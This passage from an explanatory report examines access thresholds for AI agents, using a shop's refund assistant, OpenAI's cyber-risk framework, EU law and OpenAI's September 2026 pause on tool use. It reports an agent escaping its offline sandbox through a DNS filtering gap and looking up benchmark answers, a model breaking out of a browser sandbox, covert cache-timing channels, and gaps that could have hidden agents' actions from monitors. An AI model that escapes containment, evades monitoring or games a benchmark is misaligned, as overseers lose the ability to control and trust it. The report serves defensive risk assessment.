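| Right to create credentials | Depends on the credentials | Depends on the credentials | Depends on the credentials | Yes, unless they expire with the assistant's own | No |
| A thousand copies | No | No | Yes, if each copy has its own refund limit | No | Yes |

Switching to a stronger model can cross a threshold even if it adds no connection. The "no" answers for the current model depend on boundaries that a stronger one may get past, as the Astra models did on AISI's Zero Energy range. Tests based on access are weakest in this case because the change can come entirely from the model. The shop should run the new model in the test copy and, if it finds a new path, redraw the graph before applying the five tests.

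The calendar connector is the least worrying change. It technically takes the assistant from reading data to changing it, since the assistant can now move a meeting, but a wrong entry is easy to correct. Invitations from strangers may contain planted instructions, but the assistant already reads tickets from strangers. The shop should check that the connector's token covers only the calendar and that staff don't keep passwords in calendar notes. After that, it only needs to add a row to the inventory.

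Removing the $200 cap crosses a threshold, even though the assistant could already issue refunds, because a single wrong refund could now empty the $500,000 payment account. If the shop recovered half of that money, it would still lose $250,000, which is more than the $100,000 it could absorb. The shop could go bankrupt, which is irreversible in practice even if the individual payments aren't. Raising the cap to as much as $1,000 would keep the worst run, 100 refunds in ten hours, within the $100,000 limit. Uncapped refunds don't give the assistant funds of its own, provided that the payment company sends each refund only to the card that paid.

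The right to create credentials is the most serious of the five. Suppose a faulty assistant creates a token every ten minutes, and the lead engineer finds and revokes one every fifteen. After eight hours, the assistant has created 48 tokens and the engineer has revoked 32, so 16 still work. The engineer can only catch up by removing the assistant's right to create tokens. If the shop needs the assistant to issue credentials, perhaps to let customers reset their passwords, a separate program should create them, limit what they give access to, and cancel them all when the engineer revokes the assistant's login.

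If a thousand copies of the assistant may each issue ten refunds an hour, together they can pay out $2 million an hour and empty the account in 15 minutes. If the payment company instead enforces one limit for the whole account, they can pay out at most $2,000 an hour, the same as a single assistant. The copies could still send thousands of wrong emails at once, so the shop needs a shared limit on those too.

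### When no single addition looks decisive

Access often grows in steps too small to attract a review. Suppose the shop keeps the refund cap but raises it by half every quarter, because the assistant has been reliable and customers like quick refunds:

| | Cap | Worst ten-hour run | Compared with the previous quarter | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $200 | $20,000 | – | – |
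| First raise | $300 | $30,000 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second raise | $450 | $45,000 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Third raise | $675 | $67,500 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fourth raise | $1,012.50 | $101,250 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

A manager who reviews only changes that double the possible loss would review none of these raises, even though after the fourth, the worst run could lose more than the shop could absorb. The manager can fix this by comparing each proposal with the system as it was at its last full assessment. The same doubling rule would then require a review at the second raise, when the shop could still absorb the loss.

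Money is easy to compare with a baseline because it is a single number. For other access, the assessor should keep a copy of the effective reach from the last full assessment and list every resource the system can reach now but couldn't reach then. This list can reveal combinations of access that nobody approved as a whole. Suppose another of the shop's assistants gets access to customer records in January, to support tickets in March and to email in May. Once it has email, an instruction planted in a ticket could make it send a customer's record to a stranger, even though the email connection may look the most harmless of the three.

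The operator should move the baseline only after a full assessment, not whenever somebody approves a change. Even then, successive assessments could each accept a doubling, so the original baseline is worth keeping as well. Some limits shouldn't move with the baseline. The shop's $100,000 limit, for example, depends on its finances, however often it has approved higher caps.

Gradual growth in effective reach is harder to catch if nobody makes a decision that could trigger a review. Stein notes that agents that create their own tools can expand what they can do without human effort. An operator can deal with this by recalculating effective reach on a schedule, such as monthly, as well as after each approved change.

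Stix and colleagues expect access to widen in the same way across society, probably until a malfunction could cause loss of control. They recommend deciding in advance which deployments are acceptable and preparing emergency response plans that are easy to carry out. Their forecast rests on a theoretical argument and they give no probability for it, but a fixed baseline would be useful even if they are wrong.

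### What company policies treat as a threshold

Sharkey and colleagues set the lowest threshold, since they would require an audit for every decision that expands a system's affordances, including its access during training. They consider the usual distinction between training and deployment an imperfect guide to risk, because a system that trains online may have dangerous access long before its release. A rule that covers every expansion is hard to evade, but a company that connects new tools every week may end up auditing none of them properly. Sharkey and colleagues do say that the level of auditing should rise with both capability and affordances. The five tests could help decide which expansions need a full audit and which, like the calendar connector, need only a quick check.

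OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, instead sets levels of capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

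OpenAI says Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". The level therefore describes absolute capability, so a copy of Astra with no tools is still Critical. Such a model can also turn a bounded environment into an open one. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath.

OpenAI responded largely by restricting access. It limited who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, starting with a small group of testers, and it limited what the model itself could reach. In August, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI introduced isolated testing environments and restricted network and tool access for its more capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch lists stricter isolation for internal development and use.

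OpenAI also changed the model's behaviour. In its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% helps explain why OpenAI didn't rely on refusals alone. None of these measures removed the ability that had triggered the rating. The capability level determined when OpenAI had to act, but much of what it could change was access.

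A rule that OpenAI adopted in August combines both conditions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applies stricter monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training (which rewards a model's successful attempts) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, which is a good reason not to apply it everywhere.

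A combined trigger fits the expected-loss formula well because it concentrates effort where the chance of completing a harmful action and the possible loss are both high. But it misses weaker models with wide access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Sol, and needed only a token and one request. An operator that adopts OpenAI's rule should add a second trigger for access alone, such as any credential that can delete live data.

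eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, so the levels may change. Anthropic rewrote its own Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and drops the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic has nevertheless acted on access, and began limiting its newest models' use of the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar restriction.

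### Tool access in EU law

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that do have additional duties. One criterion is the evaluation of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and "the tools it has access to", so under the Act, tool access is part of judging how capable a model is.

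Another criterion is the model's market reach, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 business users in the EU have access to it. This is close to the test for many copies, but it counts customers, not how many copies can act at once. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of its tools. Because all these criteria apply to models, giving the refund assistant the right to create credentials would not bring the model behind it any closer to the EU's threshold.

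The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists a model's affordances, such as access to tools, computing power and critical infrastructure, as a source of systemic risk separate from its capabilities and propensities. Giving a model additional tools can also be a reason for its developer to update the model report it provides to the EU's AI Office. But the Code requires developers to define their risk levels in terms of capabilities and leaves other measures optional. A developer could therefore follow the Code and still have no threshold that a new tool would cross by itself.

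The Code's definition of loss of control also matters for the revocation test. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The Code's definition is more useful to an operator, because being unable to stop a system for a week is a serious problem even if the operator eventually succeeds.

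### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped using tools with its most capable models while it repaired a boundary. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes the incident behind this decision, which happened on 20 September. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues. Its web traffic was supposed to go to an offline copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried and failed to query other search engines with its own code. It then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark for finding obscure information, and searched the benchmark's dataset for the answer. It also found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and used it to reach the public internet and a chatbot service.

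OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that the company's monitoring would detect any successful attempt. After stopping the affected run, OpenAI decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

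Help Net Security reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused work with frontier models on its research computers if that work could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. The decision depended on coupling, because tool use determined which work had to stop, and on capability, because the pause applied only to the most capable models.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and announced this on 23 October. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models still have browsers and coding environments, but these now work inside an offline collection of saved web pages instead of on the live internet, and agents can communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training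 environment* covers research settings, where models may not have finished their safety training, and not the products customers use.

In terms of the five tests, OpenAI tried to make an open environment bounded again while keeping general-purpose tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that isolation was worth the trouble. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports his argument that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams to live near them. A stored copy of the web avoids that requirement, but its isolation depends on software. The agent of 20 September was already supposed to be using such a copy, so the stored pages alone don't make the new arrangement safer.

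The case for the new arrangement rests on the isolation around the copy and on OpenAI's attempts to break it. Before training resumed, OpenAI told teams of agents built on its best hacking models to look for weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, which is a weaker result than finding no route at all. They also found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines (simulated computers that keep programs apart), and a way for isolated agents to communicate by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. An assessor drawing a reach graph would almost certainly have left out this last channel.

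OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its defences, and large-scale attempts of this kind are now part of how it decides whether training can proceed. Outside confirmation is limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.
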